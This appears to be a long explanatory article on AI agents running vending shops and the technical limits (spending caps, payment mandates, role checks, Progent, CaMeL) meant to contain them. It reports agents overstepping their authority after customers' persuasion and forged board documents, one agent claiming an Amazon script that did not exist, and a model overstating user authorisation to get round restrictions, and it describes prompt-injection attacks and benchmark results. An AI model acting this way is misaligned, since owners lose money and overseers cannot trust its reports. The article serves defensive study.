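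Petersson guesses that both agents were helpful assistants underneath, whatever their prompts said. As they talked for hours, their own messages filled the context window and crowded out information about the business, and the stern prompt lost its effect. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Clothius made T-shirts and did not have to approve Claudius's decisions, so it did not risk agreeing with them too readily.

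Andon Labs noticed something similar in its wider network of machines. Reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether a plan was feasible could counteract a stream of exploitative requests. For example, the agent that ran the Happy Hour promotion had also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. It added up the orders only after somebody asked whether the promotion was financially viable. It estimated that they would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and then cancelled them. The agent could have done this arithmetic earlier, and a compulsory check makes an agent do such sums before it answers, whether or not anyone asks.

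This explanation of why procedures worked is plausible, but Project Vend was not a controlled experiment. Nobody ran the same shop with the new procedures and the old model, or with the manager and no procedures. The timing of the profits gives some evidence about their cause. At the end of August 2025, Andon Labs reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular intervention by staff. The agents ran seven machines, with total sales of a little over $14,000. The Decoder read Anthropic's chart as showing heavy losses in April and May and steady weekly profits from October. The manager, Seymour Cash, was already setting targets for the third quarter, so it had been in charge for some time before the profits became steady.

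That is a little more evidence against the manager, but it does not show that the checklist made the difference. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, just before the steady profits began, and a more capable model may explain much of the improvement. It is safer to claim that procedures helped more than the manager did than to claim that they made the shop profitable, because the manager's approval record is direct evidence that it restrained very little.

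Later models seem to have made better use of the hierarchy. In June 2026 Backlund said that Claudius no longer quoted such low prices and so had less need of a boss to correct them. Seymour Cash had moved on to new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests. By then the agents could also buy from Amazon through a web browser, which led to a new kind of mistake. Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because it would do so itself, but Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message in time. When Claudius announced that it had placed the order, Seymour Cash took this for disobedience. It replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored instructions and that they would have to talk about its job.

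### Onions, guards and an election

According to Anthropic, Claudius had become much better by the end of 2025 at dealing with customers who acted in good faith. It could reliably find items, price them to make a profit and complete sales. But employees who tried to trick it still had a good chance of succeeding. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price to resell, and others persuaded it to end every message with a particular emoji or phrase. In the more worrying cases, the agents misjudged what they were allowed to do.

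The illegal onion contract began with a request from a product engineer, which Seymour Cash called brilliant. The proposed price was $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds. If onions cost more than that in January, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if they cost less, the customer would pay the shop. The shop would have been betting on the price of onions without handling any. At $1 a pound, for instance, it would have owed $140.

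Seymour Cash set the price by finding wholesale quotes of $0.50 to $0.80 and taking the middle. Similar research had improved Claudius's pricing, but it could not reveal the legal problem because neither agent was looking for one. Seymour Cash was even suggesting the same arrangement for other goods until an employee mentioned the Onion Futures Act. A checklist catches only the mistakes its author anticipated, and few people would have thought to include a law about onions.

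In another case, an employee reported seeing several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius first asked what they had taken so that it could message them and demand payment, although it had no way to identify them. It then offered the employee an underpaid job as security officer. When told that it could not hire anyone, it answered that the job "would need CEO approval anyway". Claudius could now refer the question to its boss, Seymour Cash, but Anthropic doesn't report giving Seymour Cash the power to hire people either.

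The manager's appointment had also gone wrong. Claudius held a staff vote to choose a name for the new CEO. Petersson recalled that one participant proposed "Jimmy Apples" and convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, had pledged the votes of all Apple's employees. Claudius counted 164,000 votes for the name and declared a revolution in democracy.

Another employee claimed that an entire section of Anthropic had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused choosing the CEO's name with choosing the CEO, and announced that Mihir had won the post. According to Anthropic, the people overseeing the project had to take control back and give it to Seymour Cash. Petersson remembers the human CEO gathering votes from friends and resigning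 the next day, but in both accounts a customer became CEO by talking to Claudius.

Claudius treated a confident statement from a customer as a decision by the owner. In Andon Labs' wider tests, another agent made a similar mistake when it created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. Better pricing tools don't prevent such mistakes, because the right answer isn't in the inventory system.

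### The test at the *Wall Street Journal*

After months of provoking Claudius, Anthropic's staff had begun to lose interest. The company wanted new opponents in a place it did not control, so it handed the agent to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where reporters tested both the first-phase and second-phase setups. The newspaper published its account in December 2025.

According to Wilkins's summary of the reporters' findings in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, Claudius started with $1,000 and much the same job as at Anthropic. At first a person had to approve its orders, but later it could place orders of up to $80 on its own. This gave it more freedom than it had in Anthropic's offices, where people continued to review purchases.

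Claudius began well, telling one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then the Slack channel opened to about 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged some 140 messages with Claudius and persuaded it to hold an economic experiment. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that her argument appealed to Claudius's "communist roots". Claudius advertised the event as an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", two hours on a Monday when everything in the machine would be free.

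The giveaway did not end on time because another staff member convinced Claudius that charging for goods broke the newspaper's rules. Others persuaded it to go beyond snacks and buy bottles of wine, a live betta fish and, despite its earlier promise, a PlayStation 5. According to PYMNTS, all of these arrived and went to staff for free.

Seymour Cash then ended the free promotion. Long responded with forged company documents in which a board suspended the manager's decision-making power and temporarily halted all profit-making sales. Seymour Cash resisted at first but eventually accepted them, and Claudius made everything free again. The reporters now had a second agent to fool, and the forgery worked because it appeared to come from a board that ranked above both agents.

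The team ended the experiment after three weeks. Wilkins puts the shop's final debt at about $1,000 and PYMNTS at more than $1,000. If both mean a balance below zero, the shop had lost around $2,000, including its starting money. Graham described the result as "enormous progress" and expected that a model like Claudius would one day make its owner a lot of money. The agent did source unusual goods and have them delivered to a busy office, but it didn't charge for them.

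It is less clear which purchases a person had approved. Under the later $80 limit, Claudius could probably have bought the fish and some of the wine without approval. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that, so ordering one should still have needed approval, but neither Wilkins nor PYMNTS reports who gave it. Because the experiment was meant to find out what Claudius would do, a reviewer might well have let an absurd order through. The limit also applied to each order separately, so thirteen orders just under it could have used up the whole starting balance.

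## Which limits can be built into an agent's tools and payments?

A limit of $80 per order, like the one at the *Wall Street Journal*, can stop an $81 order no matter what a reporter tells the agent, but it can't stop several smaller ones. Most hard limits have gaps like this. To know how much she could lose, an owner has to combine several limits and check what losses they still allow.

### Taking tools away

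The simplest hard limit is to leave a tool out. The software around a model runs only the functions that a programmer has connected, so a request for any other function produces an error. Anthropic set this kind of limit when it withheld a payment interface from Claudius.

Some newer shop software takes the same approach. In September 2026 Anthropic published open-source starter code for commerce agents, and WooCommerce, which makes software for online shops, adapted it. *Running the Claude Commerce Agent on WooCommerce* (Banerjee, 2026) describes two assistants, neither of which can place an order or take a payment alone. The shopping assistant can fill a cart but then sends the customer to the shop's ordinary checkout. The shop owner's assistant can propose prices, restocking and sales, but nothing changes until a person clicks to approve.

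The code is only for experiments and has no undo button. To reverse a price change, the owner must ask the assistant to propose the old price again, and the assistant may get the price wrong. The only log of what the assistant changed is the conversation, which a restart erases.

Leaving out a payment tool achieves little if the agent can buy things with another tool, such as a browser with a saved card or a logged-in Amazon account. The owner has to withhold the card and the login too.

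An agent may also claim to have a tool it lacks. One of Andon Labs' vending agents, running on GPT-5, told staff that it used a script to log in to the company's Amazon account and fill a cart for a person to approve. No such script existed. When Backlund pressed it for details, the agent named the script and listed its inputs. After he mentioned a possible shutdown, it offered to stop using the script. The agent could not spend money this way, but a customer who believed it might have waited for a parcel nobody had ordered.

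Owners can also narrow a tool instead of removing it. Security engineers call this least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that answers questions about stock can use a read-only database login, so the database will reject any attempt to change records. Least privilege can't prevent misuse of a permission that the task does require. An agent that handles refunds must be able to issue them, so it can also issue them to people who aren't entitled to them.

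### How much money can leave the account?

A spending cap sets the most an agent can pay in one transaction, and the card issuer or payment software declines anything larger. The cap doesn't limit the number of payments, so an owner may add a rate limit on how many can go through in an hour. She can also use a prepaid account, which holds only the money she has put in, though the agent can still waste all of it.

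Together these limits put a ceiling on the loss. Suppose each payment is at most c dollars, the agent can make at most n payments an hour, and it runs for t hours before someone stops it. It can make at most n × t payments, so it can spend at most c × n × t. It also can't spend more than B, the balance it can reach. In the worst case everything it buys is worthless, which gives:

direct loss ≤ the smaller of c × n × t and B

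An agent limited to ten payments an hour, each capped at $200, could spend up to $16,000 in eight hours (200 × 10 × 8). If its account holds only $1,000, the owner can lose at most $1,000.

In this example the cap and the rate limit don't reduce the maximum loss at all. Five payments of $200 would empty the account, and at a steady ten an hour they would take half an hour. An owner who checks the account every evening would find out too late to save any of it. With more money in the account, it matters much more how soon someone steps in:

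| Reachable balance | Hours until someone stops the agent | c × n × t | Most the owner can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 8 | $16,000 | $1,000 |
| $20,000 | 8 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| $20,000 | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

This bound holds however gullible or dishonest the model is, but only if the owner measures each quantity correctly. The reachable balance includes any overdraft, second card or automatic top-up, as well as the day's takings if they go into the same account. If customers pay in $600 while the agent is running, the $1,000 maximum becomes $1,600.

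Rate limits can also allow more payments than they appear to. If a limit of ten payments an hour resets at the start of each clock hour, an agent could make ten payments at 9:59 and ten more at 10:00, and 90 in eight hours instead of 80. Counting payments over the previous sixty minutes avoids this. The limit must also apply to the account, not to each copy of the agent. Andon Labs split its shopkeeper into parallel branches, and five branches each allowed ten payments an hour could make fifty an hour between them.

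### Sellers, prices and delays

An owner can also restrict who receives the money. The payment software declines payments to anyone not on a list of approved sellers, so an outsider can't talk the agent into paying an unknown account. The list does less to control what the agent buys. If it includes a general marketplace such as Amazon, the agent can still order a PlayStation 5. A list of approved products would prevent that, but it would also end the special orders that Claudius's customers liked.

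A price floor limits how cheaply an agent can sell an item. Seymour Cash, the AI manager of Anthropic's shop, announced that no price could have a margin under 50%, but the software didn't enforce it. The checkout could enforce such a rule by looking up what each item cost and rejecting any price below twice that amount. A mug that cost $12, for example, could not sell for less than $24.

The checkout has to apply the price floor to the amount the customer pays after any discount codes. It also needs a cost figure that the agent can't alter. A special order has no recorded cost until someone finds a supplier, so the checkout should refuse to sell it before then. Even a well-built price floor will block some sensible decisions, such as selling snacks at half price the day before they expire. It also would not have limited the refunds and store credits that Seymour Cash freely approved.

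Other limits make a payment easier to reverse. With delayed settlement, each payment waits for a fixed time, perhaps a day, during which the owner can cancel it. The owner who checks her account every evening could then recover the $1,000 she would otherwise have lost. Some suppliers, however, won't ship anything until they have the money.

In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. The supplier can see that the money exists, and the buyer doesn't lose it if nothing comes. But someone has to confirm the delivery. If the agent does this, it could release the money for a delivery it invented, just as Claudius invented a meeting with security staff. The person who restocks the machine would be a better choice.

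### How a payment mandate works

All these limits operate within the owner's bank and software, so a merchant can't see them and may not know whether an agent has permission to buy. A payment mandate is meant to prove that permission with a signed, checkable record of what a person has authorised the agent to buy, and on what terms.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that process the payment. Either mandate can be open, which sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which covers one cart at one price.

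AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates with conditions such as the maximum price, the acceptable items and the permitted sellers.
2. A separate program, which must not rely on a language model, shows these conditions to the buyer. The buyer approves them with a fingerprint or similar check, and the program signs both mandates.
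3. The signed mandates include a key that belongs to the agent, so nobody else can use them. The buyer can now leave.
4. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a cart. The merchant signs the cart to show that it will supply those tickets at that price.
5. The agent writes closed mandates for this cart and signs them with its key. Each contains a hash of the signed cart, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the contents.
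6. The agent sends the payment mandates to the buyer's digital wallet or a similar provider. The provider checks the payment against the buyer's conditions and issues a token that the merchant can charge.
7. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks the signatures, compares the hash with the current cart, and tests the cart against the buyer's conditions. It then starts the payment, and its payment processor makes a further check.

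AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to carry out all these checks, even if a company also uses a language model. Its designers treat every model as a potential attacker because they think nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an agent obeys text from an outsider.

The conditions in a mandate are hard limits that other companies can check. They include a price range, a total budget, a list of payees, a number of repeat purchases and a range of payment dates. A merchant or wallet provider that doesn't recognise a condition must reject the mandate. Either can also ask the buyer to approve the final cart personally.

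A preference such as "close to the main stage" is harder to specify than a limit of $1,000. The condition for goods must list exact product codes, so someone has to turn the buyer's preference into a list of acceptable tickets. If the list is too broad, a manipulated agent can buy the worst seats in the hall without breaking any condition. AP2's designers accept this risk and say only that the conditions limit the damage.

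A manipulated agent might also use the same open mandate twice. Two merchants could each receive a valid order for $1,000 of tickets without knowing about the other order. The specification forbids this, but it makes the part of the agent that runs on a language model responsible for following the rule. It mentions ordinary code that checks each mandate before signing as one way to enforce this but doesn't require it. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. The mandate therefore enforces the earlier bound's cap on each purchase well, but the number of purchases may depend on whether the agent's developer has put ordinary code in charge of signing.

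Developers also need to agree on units. The documentation defines the maximum in a price range as a whole number of cents, and one example follows this by writing $200 as 20000, but another gives the maximum as 100.50. A developer who confused dollars with cents could set a limit a hundred times too high.

### AP2 and ChatGPT Wallet in late 2026

AP2 is a published specification with sample code, but it is not yet a finished standard. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards, and at the same time released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the buyer is away. PYMNTS reported in April 2026 that a FIDO working group would develop payment specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google, according to Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer.

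In September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that when an agent starts a transaction, it is still unclear who is behind it and how anyone could confirm this.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that it was initially for adult US subscribers to the Pro plan. Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents pay with tokens and never receive the card number, and that the buyer confirms each purchase with Face ID. Buyers also keep their card's usual protections, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

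The wallet gives an agent less freedom than AP2 does because a person must approve every purchase. That should work for somebody shopping for a coat, but it would work less well for a shopkeeping agent, whose stock orders would each have to wait for approval.

OpenAI had already tried Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy without leaving ChatGPT. It failed commercially with Walmart, which offered about 200,000 products through it from November 2025 and had ended the trial by March. Shoppers completed purchases through Instant Checkout at roughly a third of the rate on Walmart's own site, according to Albu (2026), in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*.

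Merchants will probably have to support several protocols for some time. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises them not to wait for one to win. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are trying to make their protocols work together. Until they succeed, a limit that an owner sets under one protocol may not apply to purchases her agent makes through another.

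### Checking every tool call against rules

Mandates apply only to purchases, but an agent may also send emails, change prices and issue refunds. Software placed between the model and its tools can check all these actions by comparing each request with written rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Progent*.

A Progent rule specifies a tool and the values the agent may give it. For a shop, one rule might allow refunds of up to $50, and another might allow stock orders from three named suppliers. If the agent requests a $120 refund, Progent blocks the request and sends the agent the reason. It also blocks any request that no rule covers. The developer can have it stop the agent or ask a person instead.

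Writing rules for every possible task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's instructions and can propose changes as the agent gets more information. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read those emails and send the Slack message. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. That instruction might cause the model drafting the rules to permit the forwarding too.

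Progent guards against that by comparing the old and new rules. If the new rules allow only tool requests that the old ones already allowed, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. An ordinary logic program makes the comparison, so the wording of an email cannot cause it to give the wrong answer.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both to run the agent and to draft the rules.

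| Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking, Slack, travel and office tasks) | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB (ten kinds of agent) | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents still completed about as many of their legitimate tasks. These results somewhat understate the protection, because the experimenters approved every proposed extension of the rules, as a careless user might. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each extension, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. Progent also reduced the success rate of attacks on newer models, from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

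In the tests, the user is assumed to be honest and the attacks come from elsewhere. In a shop, the people sending requests are often the ones trying to cheat. The owner could be treated as the user and customers' messages as untrusted data, but running a shop requires refunds, discounts and purchases, so rules drafted from her instruction to run one would permit most of what a dishonest customer wants. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task requires. For example, a supplier might trick an agent into choosing its product over another that the rules also allow.

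Progent's conditions also apply to one request at a time. They can limit each refund to $50 but can't add up the day's refunds, so the payment tool has to keep that total.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for leaving an agent's text unprotected and for depending on hand-written rules, which are easy to get wrong. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's results could lead the system to loosen its own rules. The revised Progent paper addresses this last problem by requiring approval for extensions, which works only if the approver reads them.

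CaMeL works out the agent's plan from the user's request alone, so that later data can't redirect it. Shi and colleagues object that developers have to rebuild the agent to use CaMeL and that the agent becomes less useful. A fixed plan would also be awkward for a shopkeeper, whose work is mostly responding to whatever customers say next.

### $50,000 of credit for $1,000

The limit doesn't cover what an agent gives away, such as the discounts in the "Happy Hour" promotion, when everything in the shop cost $1. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Ben asked for a thousand $50 credits at that price and had to press for the full discount.

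The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. Ben asked it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed to $50,000. It called the deal "an incredible business investment" and rated Ben's trustworthiness ten out of ten. The agent then charged the $1,000 price to the credit Ben was buying, along with $13 of other orders, which left him $48,987 to spend.

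Spending caps and rate limits had nothing to block, because the only expected payment was $1,000 coming in. In a later message to Andon Labs, the agent still counted that sum as a "major cash injection" and reported an account balance of about $1,001. The account could still lose no more than its balance, but the shop now owed goods worth nearly fifty times that amount.

Andon Labs reports the $49,000 loss at retail prices. If the shop pays 60% of the retail price for its goods, supplying the remaining $48,987 worth would cost it about $29,400, which is still far more than it had.

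During the same promotion, a customer's order came to $14: $10 for a bundle of goods, $3 for three tungsten cubes and $1 for a Tesla Cybertruck. A prepaid account would have prevented the agent from buying the truck, but the agent would still have promised it to the customer for $1. A price floor would have worked better if the checkout also refused to sell any item without a recorded cost.

A payment mandate might have made matters worse. In UCP, a related standard for online shops, the stated purpose of the checkout mandate is to protect the business by proving what the buyer agreed to. But the merchant also signs the cart, so if its agent has priced a truck at $1, the customer has strong evidence of the offer.

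### Limiting what an agent can promise

A rule against selling credit for less than its face value would have prevented the credit deal. The owner could easily add this rule to the checkout, but it wouldn't cover the next customer, who might ask for free delivery for life or a guaranteed buy-back. A more general limit has to cover everything the shop owes, so software must first be able to identify those obligations.

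The shop could keep a ledger of its obligations and allow only the ledger software to issue store credit. The agent could still tell Ben on Slack that he has $50,000 in store credit, but the checkout would accept only the amount in the ledger. The software would count discounts, free goods, credits at face value, refunds in full, and special orders at the supplier's price less whatever the customer has already paid. It would reject any entry that would take the week's total above $500 and any attempt to buy credit with credit.

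Ben could then get at most ten of the $50 credits. He would pay $10 for $500 of goods, so the shop would lose $490 at retail prices instead of $49,000. The total has to include everything the agent gives away during the week, even credits that customers have already spent. Otherwise customers could spend their credit quickly and then get more.

If L is the most that the ledger lets the agent give away over the same period, the bound becomes:

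loss ≤ (the smaller of c × n × t and B) + L

With the earlier figures and an L of $500, the owner could lose up to $1,500. Unlike the first bound, this one holds only if the ledger records every obligation at its full cost. It doesn't cover a promise the agent makes on Slack and never enters in the ledger.

The shop could tell customers that only a numbered confirmation from the checkout is binding. This should reduce disputes, but a court might still side with someone who relied on what the agent wrote. Even if the owner wins, she may lose a customer. Promises will also be hard for software to identify, because a phrase like "I'll make sure you're looked after" might mean a refund, a discount or nothing.

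### Lies and unlawful terms

Software can check some of an agent's statements. If the agent says a parcel has left the warehouse, a program can look up the order. The owner could also have the software insert all prices, delivery dates and order details from the database, so that the agent never writes them.

This works only for facts that the shop has on record. The agent that invented an Amazon script was answering a question about how it worked, which a sales database doesn't record. To be sure of catching every false statement, the owner would have to restrict the agent to prepared answers, which would leave her with an ordinary menu system and little reason to pay for a language model.

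Unlawful terms can be harder still to catch, because they may contain nothing false. In the onion contract, the product, price, quantity and January date were each harmless, but the combination was illegal. Some legal limits are easier to write down. If Claudius had been required to make job offers through a form, software could have compared its offer of $10 an hour with California's minimum wage, but it made the offer in a chat message.

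Standard contracts are a partial solution. A lawyer checks a sales agreement once, and the agent may fill in only the product, quantity, price and delivery date. A person handles anything else. Most snack orders would fit such a form, but many of the odd requests that made Claudius's shop popular would not.

AP2 lets developers add new kinds of conditions to a mandate, but each one must come with an exact procedure for deciding whether a purchase meets it. For a maximum price, the procedure compares two numbers. For "agree only to lawful terms", it would have to apply the law of every place where the shop trades to any deal a customer could propose.

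## How can an agent tell who is entitled to give it instructions?

A shop owner sometimes needs to raise a refund limit or approve an unusual order, and customers must not be able to do the same. A human shopkeeper usually knows the owner by sight. An agent that deals with everyone on Slack sees only their messages, and a language model can't reliably distinguish a real instruction from text that looks like one.

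### Everything arrives as text

The software around a model joins the owner's instructions, the customer's latest message and any web page the agent has opened into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to treat the parts differently. But any token can influence what the model writes next, and nothing in the model's design prevents it from following an instruction from someone who isn't entitled to give it.

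Older software had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited by typing database commands into web forms. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the customer's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. That fix is hard to apply to an agent, which is useful partly because it acts on what it reads. If a supplier's page lists a minimum order of twelve cases, a purchasing agent should order at least twelve. If the same page includes a request for a copy of the buyer's customer list, the agent should ignore the request. Both look like conditions of sale, and only someone who understands the business can tell which to follow.

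### Prompt injection and persuasion

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022. In the Progent example, the email that told an agent to forward the whole inbox was a prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send such an email to a thousand inboxes at once without knowing who will receive it. In a shop, an attacker could hide the instruction in a product page, an invoice or a delivery notice.

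A customer can persuade an agent to make a bad decision without disguising who she is or what she wants. If she says she has had a bad week and asks for a discount, the agent knows the request comes from a customer, and its mistake is to grant it. A filter for disguised instructions would not catch her message, so an agent that resists every injection could still lose the shop money by granting such requests.

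Impersonation has something in common with both. The customers who installed a false chief executive in Anthropic's shop, and the reporter who forged board documents, argued openly with the agents but claimed an authority they did not have. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI no longer treats injection as simply a matter of filtering input and now compares it to social engineering, in which a fraudster deceives an employee. The comparison is useful for a shop because a sensible employer, knowing that staff won't see through every fraudster, tells them to check who is calling and limits what any of them can do for a convincing caller.

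### The copied Slack profile

Customers persuaded an Andon Labs agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each by exploiting a gap in its software. The software identified Slack users to the agent only by name, so the agent could not tell an employee's profile from a copy of it. No order went out, because a person still had to make the final purchase. Andon Labs conceded that better foresight could easily have prevented the incident, but added that finding every such flaw before deployment is difficult.

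Verified identities would have exposed the copy. Slack gives each account its own identifier, which stays the same when the user changes their name or photo. The software could have looked up the identifier in a list of staff, found no match, and labelled the message as coming from a customer. No wording in the message could have changed the label, because the software would have assigned it without using the model.

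The label alone might not have protected the laptops. A model that reads "customer" beside a message can still agree to what the customer wants, as another Andon Labs agent did with the $1 Cybertruck. The identity check protects the shop better if it also controls access to the tools. The owner gives each account a role and lists what each role may do. Customers may place orders at the listed price, staff may also approve refunds, and only the owner may change a price limit or assign a role. When the agent calls the pricing tool, the software checks the role of the account that made the request and refuses the change if the role doesn't allow it.

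With roles like these, the staff vote in Anthropic's shop could not have given a new chief executive any power. Claudius could still have announced the result, but the list of roles would have stayed the same. The forged board documents would also have failed, because posting a document on Slack does not change the list. Between companies, a digital signature can replace the account identifier, as it does in a payment mandate.

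The software has to look up a person's role in its own records, not rely on the agent's account of who approved what. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found that the model worked around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In tests, Anthropic also found that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model.

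Even an identity check that always identifies the right account has two gaps. It can't tell who is typing, so a thief who gets into the owner's account has the owner's powers. It also doesn't cover the material that people ask the agent to read. Suppose a verified member of staff asks the agent to compare two suppliers' websites, and one site contains a hidden instruction to order fifty cases. If the agent follows it and staff are allowed to order stock, the software will let the order through because an authorised account made the original request.

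### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers try to close the second gap by training models to rank the sources of an instruction. The usual ranking puts the developer's or owner's standing instructions first and the user's messages second. Text returned by a tool, such as a web page, ranks last and should count only as information. Developers train the model on many examples in which a web page or email contains an instruction, and reward it for carrying on with the user's task.

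The result is still a soft limit, but it has become much stronger. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into leading models. It built a benchmark from 1,804 of the attacks that worked on several models, covering 37 scenarios such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Anthropic reports these results:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
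|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so Anthropic's September figures describe the previous model.

A rate of 0.1% is low for one shop, but if an attacker sends the same email to the agents of a thousand shops that resemble the benchmark, about one attack should succeed. The rate also depends heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% within 15 attempts when Anthropic launched the model. By September, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, the same model's rate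 was 4.8%.

Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also tests its models against attackers that adapt. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was a program that had learned to attack the same scenarios used in the test, and it got 200 attempts at each. The browser test used attacks that people had developed against an older model, and allowed ten attempts. The safeguards include software that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it and, in the browser, a second check that blocks dangerous actions.

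| Setting for Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios with any success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, strongest attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Every successful attack in the unprotected coding test got through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system hands requests to that model when a filter flags them as a possible cybersecurity risk. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A shop's messages would probably trigger the filter much less often than code does, so the browser figures are a better guide for an agent that buys from websites.

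These figures are much better than those from the start of the year. VentureBeat reported in February that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. The tests may differ, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it.

OpenAI has been more guarded, calling prompt injection a threat that was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, which is how a purchasing agent gets most of its information. Determined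 attackers have beaten many published defences, including some that had done well in their developers' own tests.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 with CaMeL, a design that assumes the model will sometimes follow injected instructions and limits what can happen as a result. As Tallam and Miller explain in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), it divides the work between a privileged model, which sees the user's request and writes a plan, and a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted material.

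Suppose the owner asks her agent to find a supplier's price for chocolate milk and email it to her assistant, Maria. The privileged model, which never sees the supplier's page, writes a short program that opens the page, gets the price and sends it to Maria. The quarantined model reads the page but has no tools, and the program accepts only a number from it. If the page contains an order to send the customer list to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to obey it, but it can't send anything and can at worst return a false price.

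CaMeL also attaches a label to every piece of data, recording where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a written policy. The owner's policy might allow an email to include a price from a supplier's website, but not allow the website to supply the recipient's address.

This gives strong protection but leaves many tasks unfinished. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Shi and colleagues also used to test Progent, which leaves a third undone. Later reruns were less favourable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with its policy checks switched on, and that a rival design completed about twice as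 many. Both reruns come from researchers promoting their own systems, and one of them had to adapt CaMeL's software to its test, so CaMeL may be able to complete more tasks than they found.

Many of the failures arise because agents have to act on text from untrusted sources. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that an agent cannot do a task that requires acting on an untrusted file unless someone first vouches for the file's contents. Customers' messages raise the same problem.

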